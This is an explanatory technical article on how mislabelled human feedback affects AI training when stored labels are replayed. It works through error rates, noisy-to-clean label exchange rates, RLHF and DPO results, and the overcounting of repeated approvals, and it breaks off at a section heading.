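# Learning from noisy human feedback when stored labels are reused

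## Human labels, their errors, and how they are stored and reused

Developers train many AI systems on recorded human judgements, called labels. People record whether what a system did was right, acceptable, or better than an alternative, and a training program adjusts the system to fit those labels. Some labels are wrong, and they usually stay in the data because nobody knows which ones they are. Developers also train on the same labels repeatedly, since collecting new ones takes people's time.

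Suppose a reviewer watches a software agent (a program that chooses actions), approves or rejects what it does, and is wrong one time in five. The training program stores her 1,000 verdicts, about 200 of them wrong, and draws each one fifty times. So the agent trains on 50,000 verdicts. About 10,000 of these are wrong, but they are the same 200 or so mistakes repeated fifty times each.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, used nearly this setup for small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their reviewer was a script that compared each action with an expert program's choice, and they flipped its verdicts at rates from 10% to 40%. This let them control the errors exactly, which isn't possible with a human reviewer.

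### What people record and what learns from it

A class label assigns an input to a category, such as "spam". An approval is a yes-or-no verdict on an action. A corrective action gives more information than an approval because the reviewer writes down what the agent should have done instead. A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same request the labeller thought was better. These forms differ in how much a known mistake reveals about the correct label. If an approval is wrong, the correct verdict is the opposite one, but if a class label is wrong and there are 100 categories, any of the other 99 could be correct.

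Class labels usually train a classifier, which predicts the category of new inputs. The other forms usually train a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions or responses, often through a reward model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, RLHF, as three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy for high scores. The reward model then scores responses no person has seen, so if it has learned a labeller's mistake, that mistake can affect scores well beyond the original case.

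Li and colleagues do not use a reward model. Their program multiplies each verdict f, which is +1 or −1, by the gradient of log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. Approval makes the action more likely in that situation and rejection makes it less likely, so a wrong verdict changes the policy as much as the correct one would, but in the opposite direction.

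### Error rates and three kinds of noise

The error rate ε is the probability that a recorded label differs from the clean label, the one free of labelling error. For labels with two values, it is the probability of a flip. Different kinds of noise can have the same error rate. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the noise is symmetric. If a reviewer approves 30% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones, and the two are equally common, her overall error rate is also 20%, but the noise is class-conditional because the chance of error depends on the true label. If she never errs on the easy 60% of cases and guesses on the other 40%, her error rate is again 20%, but the noise is input-dependent (some papers write "instance-dependent").

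Most exact results about noisy labels assume symmetric noise at a fixed rate. Li and colleagues make the same assumption, and also assume that the trainer knows the rate and that each action in a given situation has exactly one correct verdict.

Papers also count errors differently. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games from choices between pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. For their reward model, they assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers to a two-way question are right, so that is an error rate of 5% in the terms used here.

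### Passes, replay and the store

A pass, or epoch, uses every stored label once in training. Agents that learn while they act seldom work through complete passes. Instead, their training program keeps past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws small random batches from it, a method called experience replay.

Systems differ in what their buffers hold. Li and colleagues store the situation, the action and the human-style label together, so every replay repeats the label. Ibarz and colleagues used two buffers. A replay buffer held the agent's own moves without rewards, and the current reward model scored those moves afresh at every draw. A separate annotation buffer kept every human choice throughout training. After each of 500 rounds of play, the program trained the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 labelled pairs from the annotation buffer. This makes 50 million draws from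 a buffer that grew to 6,800 labels, or more than 7,000 draws per label on average.

### Rereading, second labels and new cases

Sampling a stored label again adds no new human feedback; it changes only what the learner has learned from the label. If a reviewer wrongly approved an action, the label is still wrong the seven-thousandth time the learner samples it.

Paying for a second label on the same case adds a new judgement, which can contradict the first, but no new case. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project in which people chose between summaries, found that taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have reached about 81% if the labellers' errors were independent and the researchers were always right. If the researchers erred as often as the labellers did, the predicted figure drops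 to 78%, so the researchers' errors may explain much of the shortfall.

A second label from a different person can disagree with the first because their tastes differ or because one of them was careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of checking how careful an annotator is, using either an expert's answers or the annotator's own answers to repeated questions. Checking annotators against themselves worked better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where preferences were close to evenly split, because it excludes differences between people.

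A label on a new case can also be wrong, but it covers a situation that the stored labels do not. The number of rows in a dataset can overstate how many different cases it covers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person in one sitting about one request. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

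### Clean preferences are random too

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

When two responses have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. The higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time when it leads by 1, and 95% of the time when it leads by 3. So with a lead of 1, about 27% of labels favour the lower-scoring response even when labellers make no mistakes, and more care would not reduce that share.

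Labelling errors add to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft (Páez Franco, 2024), simulates both by generating a Bradley-Terry preference and then reversing it with a set probability. If that probability is ε, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability that a is preferred, the chance that the record favours a is ε + (1 − 2ε)P. When a has a lead of 1, our reviewer's error rate of 20% lowers this chance from 73% to 64%.

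The formula describes real choices fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers compared the predicted probabilities with held-out human choices. The probabilities from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness closely matched those choices, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Because this check uses recorded labels, it cannot distinguish randomness in people's preferences from errors in recording them.

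### Error and disagreement

Two labellers can disagree without either being wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes errors from legitimate disagreement by checking whether the labels contradict each other. If response A is recorded as preferred to B, but A is graded "normal" and B "good", the record contains an error. If two labellers both prefer A, but one grades B "normal" and the other grades it "bad", the disagreement is legitimate. Because the test counts only contradictions as errors, it will miss a careless labeller whose answers happen to be consistent.

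Annotators sometimes disagree because of how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately, and in a comparison run asked them for one overall preference. Agreement was five to seven percentage points lower for the single question, presumably because people weighed the two qualities differently.

A harder objection is that some cases have no clean label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at ratings of chatbot replies in which the same person had scored identical content more than once. One annotator gave a stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot, and four looked like task confusion or careless reading.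 Those classifications are open to dispute, since someone who scores the same reply 10 and then 100 may just be clicking through. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. If they are right, a single ε describes such data poorly, because using one presupposes a correct answer from which the label departs.

### How often people err or disagree

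Few studies report direct error rates for human labels, because measuring them requires a standard of correctness. Ibarz and colleagues report mistake rates of 5% to 10% for the contractors who judged their Atari clips. These mistakes did serious damage in only one of the games, Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the apparent mistakes in that game may have reflected a different aim, because the annotator penalised deaths that the official score ignores.

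Studies of language models usually report agreement. Recent examples include *TaP* (2025), on automatically generated preference data; *SocialArena* (2026), on the social intelligence of chatbots; *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026); and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries.

| Work | Whose answers, and on what | Agreement |
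|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labeller and researcher, two summaries | 73% ± 3 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworker and researcher, two chat replies | about 63% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
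| Same work | Labellers who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers: helpfulness / safety / one overall question | 69.00% / 66.53% / 61.65% |
| *TaP* | Pairs of annotators; A, B or tie | close to 80% |
| *SocialArena* | All three annotators, four options | 39.18% |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | All five judges of a conversation turn | about 25% |
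| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68.0% |

The figures near the bottom are low partly because three people agree unanimously less often than two do, and because four options leave more room to differ. In *SocialArena*, two of the three annotators agreed on another 52.54% of items beyond the unanimous ones, so a randomly chosen pair agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

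Raw agreement on yes-or-no verdicts can make labels look more reliable than they are. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), annotators judging whether a user would be satisfied agreed 68% to 77% of the time. But most annotators answered "yes" on about four items in five, so chance alone would have produced 67% or 68% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that annotators achieved, was only 0.09 to 0.28. The same problem is likely when people approve or reject the work of a mostly competent agent, because most of their answers will also be "yes".

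The three-day repeat is small (ten people, 75 comparisons) but perhaps the most informative entry, because it compares people's answers only with their own earlier answers. Ignoring ties, if two independent answers each match a person's usual choice with probability 0.8, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. That rate fits a person with fixed tastes who errs one time in five, but it fits equally well a person who never errs and whose Bradley-Terry preference is 80 to 20. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases, so they are not error rates, and estimating ε requires further assumptions or data.

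These figures suggest that ε is not constant. People repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on cases they had discussed, though some of that increase may reflect colleagues persuading one another.

### Scarce human time

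Ibarz and colleagues estimate 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 represents about nine hours of work. They say preference labelling yields "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". Their contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, and between sessions the agent went through roughly twelve rounds of play and training on the labels it already had. Developers can pay for more human attention, but Casper and colleagues point out that any finite budget forces a trade-off between the amount of feedback and its quality, and that people paid per example have a reason to hurry.

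Reusing labels takes computing time but no human time, and the amount of reuse varies enormously. The Atari reward model was trained on each label thousands of times. Anthropic's researchers typically trained their reward models for a single pass over the labels. OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that a reward model tends to overfit after one pass, but they made 16 passes over their labellers' written demonstrations because people's ratings of the results kept improving.

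A learner can perform poorly because it has had too few updates to learn what is in the store, because the store covers too few cases, because too many of its labels are wrong, or because the labels concern behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Reusing stored labels addresses the first problem by providing more updates. Which of the other problems can it reduce, and at what error rate does it begin to do harm?

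## What a noisy label is worth when its error rate is known

The reviewer who errs one time in five gets about 800 of 1,000 verdicts right. If her errors are random and nobody knows which verdicts are wrong, all 1,000 together are worth at most 360 clean verdicts. That figure applies when the learner uses each verdict only once, but in practice learners usually make repeated passes.

### Deriving the exchange rate

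An approval counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, and m is the average verdict that a reviewer who never erred would give. If 75% of the agent's actions deserve approval, m is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The trainer wants to estimate m from the recorded verdicts. This is simpler than training a policy, but the two are related. The method of Li and colleagues multiplies each verdict by a gradient, so the average verdict on an action determines how far the policy moves towards it.

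Under symmetric noise a verdict keeps its sign with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε. The recorded average is therefore

(1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m.

With ε = 0.2 the average shrinks to 0.6m, so a true approval rate of 75% appears in the records as 65%. A trainer who knows ε can remove this bias by dividing every recorded verdict by 1 − 2ε, which turns +1 and −1 into +1.67 and −1.67. The average is now correct, but the individual values lie further from it. Each of them squares to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so their variance is

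1/(1 − 2ε)² − m²,

compared with 1 − m² for clean verdicts.

The variance of an average is the variance of one label divided by the number of labels. If good and bad actions are equally common, so that m = 0, a clean label has variance 1 and a corrected noisy label has variance 1/0.36, or 2.78. An average of 1,000 corrected noisy labels therefore has the same standard error as an average of 360 clean ones, 0.053.

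If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the set is worth only 360 clean labels, because a wrong label does more damage than a missing one. Each wrong label cancels a right one, which leaves a net 600, or 60% of the signal. The random scatter stays the same size. Halving the scatter takes four times as many labels, so 60% of the signal is worth 0.6² = 36% of the labels. If the trainer could find and delete the wrong labels, 800 clean ones would remain.

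An even split between good and bad actions is the best case for noisy labels. In general, one clean label is worth

1 + (1/(1 − 2ε)² − 1)/(1 − m²)

noisy ones, and this number rises as the clean verdicts become more one-sided. If 95% of an agent's actions deserve approval (m = 0.9), 1,000 of our reviewer's verdicts are worth only 97 clean ones. She will reject about 23% of the actions, and 19 of those 23 percentage points are mistakes. So noise costs most when the trainer wants to measure how often a mostly competent agent fails.

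All this assumes symmetric noise at a rate the trainer knows. If the trainer assumes ε = 0.2 when it is 0.3, the corrected average converges to two-thirds of m, and collecting more labels does not remove the error.

The two other reviewers from the earlier comparison also err one time in five, but their labels are worth different amounts. One approves 30% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones, so her recorded average is 0.2 + 0.6m. The trainer subtracts 0.2 before dividing by 0.6, and at m = 0 her 1,000 verdicts are worth 375 clean ones. The other reviewer never errs on the easy 60% of cases and guesses on the rest. If the trainer can tell easy cases from hard ones, her 1,000 verdicts are worth 600 clean ones on easy cases and nothing on hard ones. If the trainer can't, dividing by 0.6 gives the average for the easy cases alone, which may be far from the average for all cases.

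### Information per label

Information theory offers a second way to value a noisy label. A clean verdict on an evenly split question carries one bit. If the verdict may be wrong, part of that bit is lost to uncertainty about the error. The loss is the binary entropy of ε,

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

so a noisy label carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits.

| Error rate ε | Noisy labels per clean label, 1/(1 − 2ε)² | Clean equivalent of 1,000 noisy labels | Information per label, 1 − H(ε) |
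|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 640 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 360 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 160 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.4 | 25 | 40 | 0.03 bits |

The table assumes symmetric noise and an even split. Its two measures of value differ because one is based on precision in estimating an average and the other on total information. At ε = 0.2, a clean label is worth 2.78 noisy ones by the first measure and 3.6 by the second. As ε approaches 0.5, both measures fall roughly in proportion to (1 − 2ε)², and the information per label is about 0.72 × (1 − 2ε)² bits.

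The limited information in each label also sets a minimum number of labels that any learner needs. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, divide the information a learner must acquire by the information in one example. Picking one rule out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits. So even a learner that has unlimited computing power and knows the error rate exactly needs at least 10 clean labels, or about 36 labels at ε = 0.2 and 344 at ε = 0.4, to identify the rule almost surely.

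A trainer can use the second column of the table to choose between noisy and clean labels. It is better to buy noisy ones if they cost less than (1 − 2ε)² times the price of clean ones, which is 36% of the clean price at ε = 0.2 and 4% at ε = 0.4.

By the same arithmetic, labels on new cases are worth more than second opinions on old ones. Three of our reviewer's verdicts on three different actions are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean labels. If three reviewers with the same error rate judge one action, their majority verdict will be wrong 10.4% of the time and worth 0.63 of a clean label. Even a hundred opinions on that action cannot be worth more than one clean label. Second opinions make more sense when new cases are scarce or expensive to produce.

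### Choosing between rules

A learner usually has to find a rule that separates good actions from bad ones, which is harder than estimating one average. Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that randomly flipped labels slow this search but don't bias it toward a wrong rule.

Suppose a candidate rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of cases. It disagrees with a recorded label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong. Together these happen with probability

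q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

At ε = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. For any two rules, the better one disagrees less often as long as ε is below one half. But the noise shrinks the gap in this example from 10 points to 6, and the number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² in learning theory comes from this relationship.

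The full result appears in a recent survey chapter, Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them exactly right, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees least often with the labels. If the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2ε)²),

the chosen rule has a true error below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner does not need the exact error rate, since the guarantee also holds with any upper limit on ε that is below one half.

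Angluin and Laird's running example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official should be right at least 80% of the time (τ = 0.2), with 98% confidence (δ = 0.02). If the official chooses among 1,000 rules, the formula gives about 1,600 inspections at ε = 0.2 and 576 at ε = 0, a ratio of 2.78, as in the table.

These numbers are loose upper bounds, so fewer labels may be enough. For clean labels, where the official can discard any rule that makes a single mistake, a separate theorem shows that 55 inspections are enough. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a tighter bound for noisy labels, which grows with 1/τ rather than 1/τ². In the other direction, Gentile and Helmbold proved that for some common classes of rules, such as those that divide cases with a straight line or a plane, any constant rate of noise adds a factor of log(1/τ) to the number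 of examples required. This factor grows slowly as the accuracy demanded rises, so for these classes a single exchange rate between noisy and clean labels is only an approximation.

Disagreements between candidate rules and the labels can also be used to estimate the error rate ε. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate ε, so if one is among the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate estimates ε. If every candidate is somewhat wrong, the estimate will be too high. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule.

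### How a learner can become more accurate than its labellers

Because the noise does not change how the rules rank, a learner with enough labels can find a rule that errs far less often than the person who supplied them. It does this by, in effect, taking a majority vote of the labels. Suppose our reviewer judges five situations that all call for the same verdict. Each verdict is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time, or 1.2% with eleven situations. A learner gets this benefit only if it treats the situations as alike, because fitting each recorded verdict separately reproduces her mistakes.

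Scoring a learner against noisy labels can hide its improvement over them. Our reviewer is right 80% of the time, so a perfect learner would score 80% on her new verdicts. A learner that agrees with her 77% of the time scores below her own accuracy, but its true error rate is only 5%, compared with her 20%.

When ε = 0.5, no amount of voting helps. The recorded verdict is unrelated to the action, so the term (1 − 2ε)q is zero and every rule, good or bad, disagrees with half the labels. The correction would require dividing by zero. A reviewer who was wrong 80% of the time would be more useful, provided the trainer knew her error rate, because reversing her verdicts would reduce it to 20%.

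The limit of one half applies only to labels with two values. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the correct class remains the most common label until the error rate reaches 90%.

The average error rate can also mislead when error rates vary from case to case. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which should receive a positive label. The first kind makes up 10% of cases, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90%, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, while a rule that wrongly calls the first kind negative disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore tend to pick the wrong one, even though the average error rate is below one half, and more labels make this more likely. This can't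 happen if the error rate is below one half for every case, although cases with rates close to one half still take many labels to learn.

Errors chosen to mislead are worse still. Many learners can reach any desired accuracy under random flips, but in several adversarial settings the error rate limits the accuracy any learner can reach, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts.

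### Preference labels and DPO

The same factor appears in work on language models. DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed its loss so that flips at a known rate average out. They then bounded the gap between the expected reward of the trained policy and that of the best possible policy. The gap is at most of order

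(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of preference pairs and d is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. At ε = 0.2 the noise makes the bound 1.67 times as large, and at ε = 0.4 five times. Since the bound falls with the square root of n, offsetting the noise takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, again 2.78 and 25.

The proof assumes that labels flip independently at a known rate, that the starting model's responses cover the relevant possibilities well, and that the policy is "log-linear", meaning that only a linear scoring layer learns. For a full neural network, the bound on the error in the policy's parameters contains a term that does not shrink with more data. The results for clean and noisy labels are both upper bounds, so their ratio measures how much noise weakens the guarantee. Noise could increase the actual error by a smaller or larger factor.

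In one test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews with positive sentiment, using 10,000 preference pairs of which they had flipped 40%. With the corrected loss, the model earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as a model trained on clean pairs. At the exchange rate of 25 noisy pairs to one clean pair, the noisy pairs were worth about 400 clean ones. The task may have been easy enough to learn from 400 clean pairs, so the result is compatible with that rate but doesn't test it.

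Many developers train without correcting the loss for label noise. Im and Li (2025) analysed this practice for DPO and two related losses in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They assume that labels flip independently and that the model's internal representations of the cases form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the model's error on new cases stays close to zero until ε comes near 0.5. The gap between 0.5 and the highest tolerable ε shrinks roughly as √(log n/n), where n is the number of training labels, so the model tolerates more noise with more data. With looser clusters, their guarantee requires a number of labels that grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic terms, where γ measures how tight the clusters are.

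The exchange rate matters most to a trainer who is short of data. If 1,000 clean labels would be far more than a task requires, losing 640 of them may barely reduce accuracy. Im and Li found this pattern in simulations with 200 to 2,000 cases, and when they fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express particular attitudes. Accuracy held up at higher error rates for statements about "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model's representations separated widely, than for statements about "desire to remove safety precautions", which they separated less. Training made ten passes over the labels in the simulations and two for the language model, so these results don't show what happens when each label is used only once.

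### Many noisy labels against few clean ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran an early large experiment on label quantity and quality in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small neural network still classified 91% of test images correctly at a ratio of 100 to 1, when only about 11 labels in 101 were right. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% at a ratio of 10 to 1.

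This robustness depended on having a lot of data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the totals are 22,000 and 510,000, a 23-fold increase. This is close to what the exchange rate predicts. If a label is genuine with probability s and random otherwise, the signal shrinks by a factor of s, just as it shrinks by 1 − 2ε under flips, so the required total should grow as 1/s². Here s falls from 1/11 to 1/51, which gives a 21.5-fold increase. Two round numbers from one task are weak evidence, but they agree with the theory in a setting where its assumption of independent errors holds by construction.

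The network also tolerated wrong labels that favoured particular classes, as long as the correct class remained at least slightly more likely than any other. Clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, treated the question as a budget problem. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, trained on 8,000 correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and varied how they split the budget between the two. The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no language tasks.

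| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels bought |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% ± 3 | 100% |
| $65 | 70% ± 2 | 100% |
| $257 | 77% ± 2 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% ± 2 | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% ± 1 | 0% |

Buying only weak labels was best on a small budget, and buying only correct labels was best on a large one. On budgets in between, a mixture did better than either alone.

The exchange rate does not predict this switch. At a tenth of the price, labels with independent errors are the better purchase at any budget whenever (1 − 2ε)² is above 0.1, meaning they are right more than 66% of the time. Mallen and Belrose explain the switch by convergence: once the strong model has learned most of what it can from the weak labels, another dollar spent on them adds little. Independent errors would not stop progress, because they average out as labels accumulate. But the weak labels all came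 from one small model, which probably makes similar mistakes on similar questions, and such errors don't average out. Alternatively, the weak labels may have been right less than 66% of the time on some tasks, although that would not explain why they were the better purchase at small budgets.

The balance also depends on how much the learner already knows. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A model that can already do a task needs labels mainly to identify the task, and a few correct ones may be enough.

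## Many passes over noisy labels compared with one pass over clean labels

A learner trained on stored labels can be wrong because it has had too few updates to learn all it can from them, or because some of the labels are mistaken or they cover too few cases. Another pass over the same labels reduces only the error from too few updates. Once the learner fits the labels as well as it can, further passes do not reduce the remaining error and can increase it.

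### Ten readings of 1,000 labels

Suppose the clean average m of our reviewer's verdicts is 0.5. After the trainer corrects her 1,000 stored verdicts for her 20% error rate, their average happens to be 0.55. The standard error is 0.05, so a difference of this size is common.

Suppose the true average is 0.5 and the stored labels average 0.55. A learner starts from an estimate of 0, and each pass closes half the remaining gap to the stored average. Its estimate is 0.275 after one pass, 0.41 after two, 0.48 after three and 0.52 after four. After ten passes it is 0.5495, about a thousand times closer to the stored average than at the start but still about 0.05 from the true average. The estimate was closest to the true average after the fourth pass, only because the stored average happened to be too high and the estimate crossed 0.5 on its way up. If the stored average had been 0.45, the estimate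 would have approached 0.45 and never reached 0.5.

The table shows the precision of the estimate when good and bad actions are equally common. It assumes symmetric noise at a known rate.

| Labels | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 noisy labels, read once | 0.053 |
| The same 1,000 noisy labels, read ten times | 0.053 |
| 1,000 clean labels, read once | 0.032 |
| The 1,000 noisy labels, wrongly counted as 10,000 | 0.017 |

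The last figure is wrong and would make the noisy labels look more precise than the same number of clean ones. A 95% confidence interval built from it would contain the true average only about 46% of the time.

### One approval counted five times

Bayesian learners, which update a probability as evidence arrives, can make the same mistake. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, derived a formula that turns approvals and rejections into the probability that an action is right:

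P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Here C is the labeller's accuracy, or 1 − ε, and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections for that action in that situation. The formula starts from even odds, and each net approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). C is 0.8 for our reviewer, so each net approval multiplies the odds by four. One net approval gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and five give 0.999.

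Five separate approvals justify a probability of 0.999 that an action is correct if their errors are independent. If a replay buffer instead returns one approval five times, and the program adds 1 to Δ each time, the formula again gives 0.999, although the approval still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Among 1,000 such actions, about 200 will be mistakes, compared with the one or so that the formula predicts.

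If every label is replayed equally often and there is no other evidence, overcounting doesn't change which verdict has more support, but it can when some labels are replayed more often than others. For example, two rejections and one approval should give Δ = −1, but if the buffer returns the approval five times and each rejection twice, Δ becomes +1.

Overcounting also matters when the program combines labels with other evidence. Griffith and colleagues multiply the probabilities from human feedback by those from the agent's experience of rewards. Suppose the agent is choosing between two actions, and its experience gives action A a 5% chance of being better. The reviewer mistakenly approves A once. If the program counts her approval once, the probability of A rises to 17%, and the agent still prefers the other action. The probability rises to 98% if the program counts the same approval five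 times.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the trainer knows C. When the program combines the actions in a situation, it also assumes that exactly one of them is right. Griffith and colleagues met these conditions by using a simulated teacher in small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher gave new labels as the agent acted, so it was valid to count each one. When half the actions were labeled with 80% accuracy, the agent earned more reward on average in both games than one without feedback. A program that replays labels can keep the formula valid by counting each label only once, however many times it is drawn.

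### What each pass is worth

Computing an average or a count takes only one pass over the labels, but most AI systems learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a small adjustment after each label or small batch of labels. After one pass, such a learner may still be much less accurate than its labels allow. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) worked out how much additional passes help in linear regression, where the learner predicts a numerical label from a weighted sum of inputs.

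In their model each label is the correct weighted sum plus an independent random error ξ, with mean zero and variance σ². With a single input x, the gap between the learner's weight and the correct one changes at each update as follows:

new gap = (1 − ηx²) × old gap + ηxξ,

where η is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. The first term shrinks the gap, and the second adds some of the label's error. A small η averages the errors over many labels but closes the gap slowly. A learner that gets only one pass needs a larger η to finish in time, and its weights then keep jumping about with each new error. Extra passes help because they make room for a smaller η. But the learner meets the same ξ each time it returns to a case, so rereading can't average that error away.

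Yan and colleagues measure the benefit of reuse by the effective reuse rate, E(K, N). A dataset used once needs E(K, N) times as many labels to match K passes over N labels. They tune the learning rate separately for each side of the comparison and hold it constant during training. Their two main theorems give the following results for large N.

| Number of passes K | Expected error above the unavoidable minimum | Effective reuse rate |
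|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than ln N | (σ²T/8λ) × ln(KN)/(KN) | About K |
| Much larger than ln N | σ²d/(2N) | About (T/4λd) × ln N |

Here d is the number of weights, T is the total variance of the inputs, and λ is their variance in the direction in which they vary least. In the first row, K and N appear only as a product, apart from a constant, so each pass reduces the error nearly as much as a fresh dataset would. In the second row, the error does not depend on K. It has a floor of σ²d/(2N), which more labels or less noise would lower.

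We can check the floor against the reviewer example. Estimating her average verdict is a regression with one weight and an input that always equals 1. The variance of a corrected label at an even split is σ² = 2.78, so the floor is 2.78/2,000 = 0.00139. This is half the square of 0.053, the standard error in the earlier table, because Yan and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error.

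The theorems use the natural logarithm, which comes from balancing the noise against an exponential decay. For N = 1,000, ln N is 6.9. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, T/(λd) is 1, and the ceiling on the reuse rate is 6.9/4, or about 1.7. Unlimited passes over 1,000 labels are then equivalent to one pass over roughly 1,700. For a million labels, the ceiling is 3.5. If the inputs are uneven, with an average variance across directions ten times the smallest, the ceilings rise to 17 and 35.

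These ceilings are rough guides at such sizes. The proof requires a fixed number of weights, bounded inputs that vary at least a little in every direction, and a number of passes that grows no faster than N^0.1. N^0.1 overtakes ln N only when N is above about 3 × 10^15, so the theorem's second row strictly applies only to datasets that large. In simulations with 100 weights and far fewer labels, though, the reuse rate grew with the logarithm of N until it approached K, as predicted.

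The floor is better supported than the ceilings because it matches the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on how accurately anyone can estimate d weights from N noisy labels. A better training method therefore wouldn't get below it without additional information.

Developers usually reduce the learning rate as training proceeds, which removes much of the advantage of rereading. In the averaging example, a learner that adjusts by 1/t of the gap at the t-th label computes the exact average in one pass, so further passes are useless. For linear regression in general, Yan and colleagues found that with a suitably decaying rate the ceiling no longer grows with N and is instead on the order of the inputs' largest variance in any direction divided by their smallest. Repeated passes still reach the same floor.

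### When reuse improves the rate of learning

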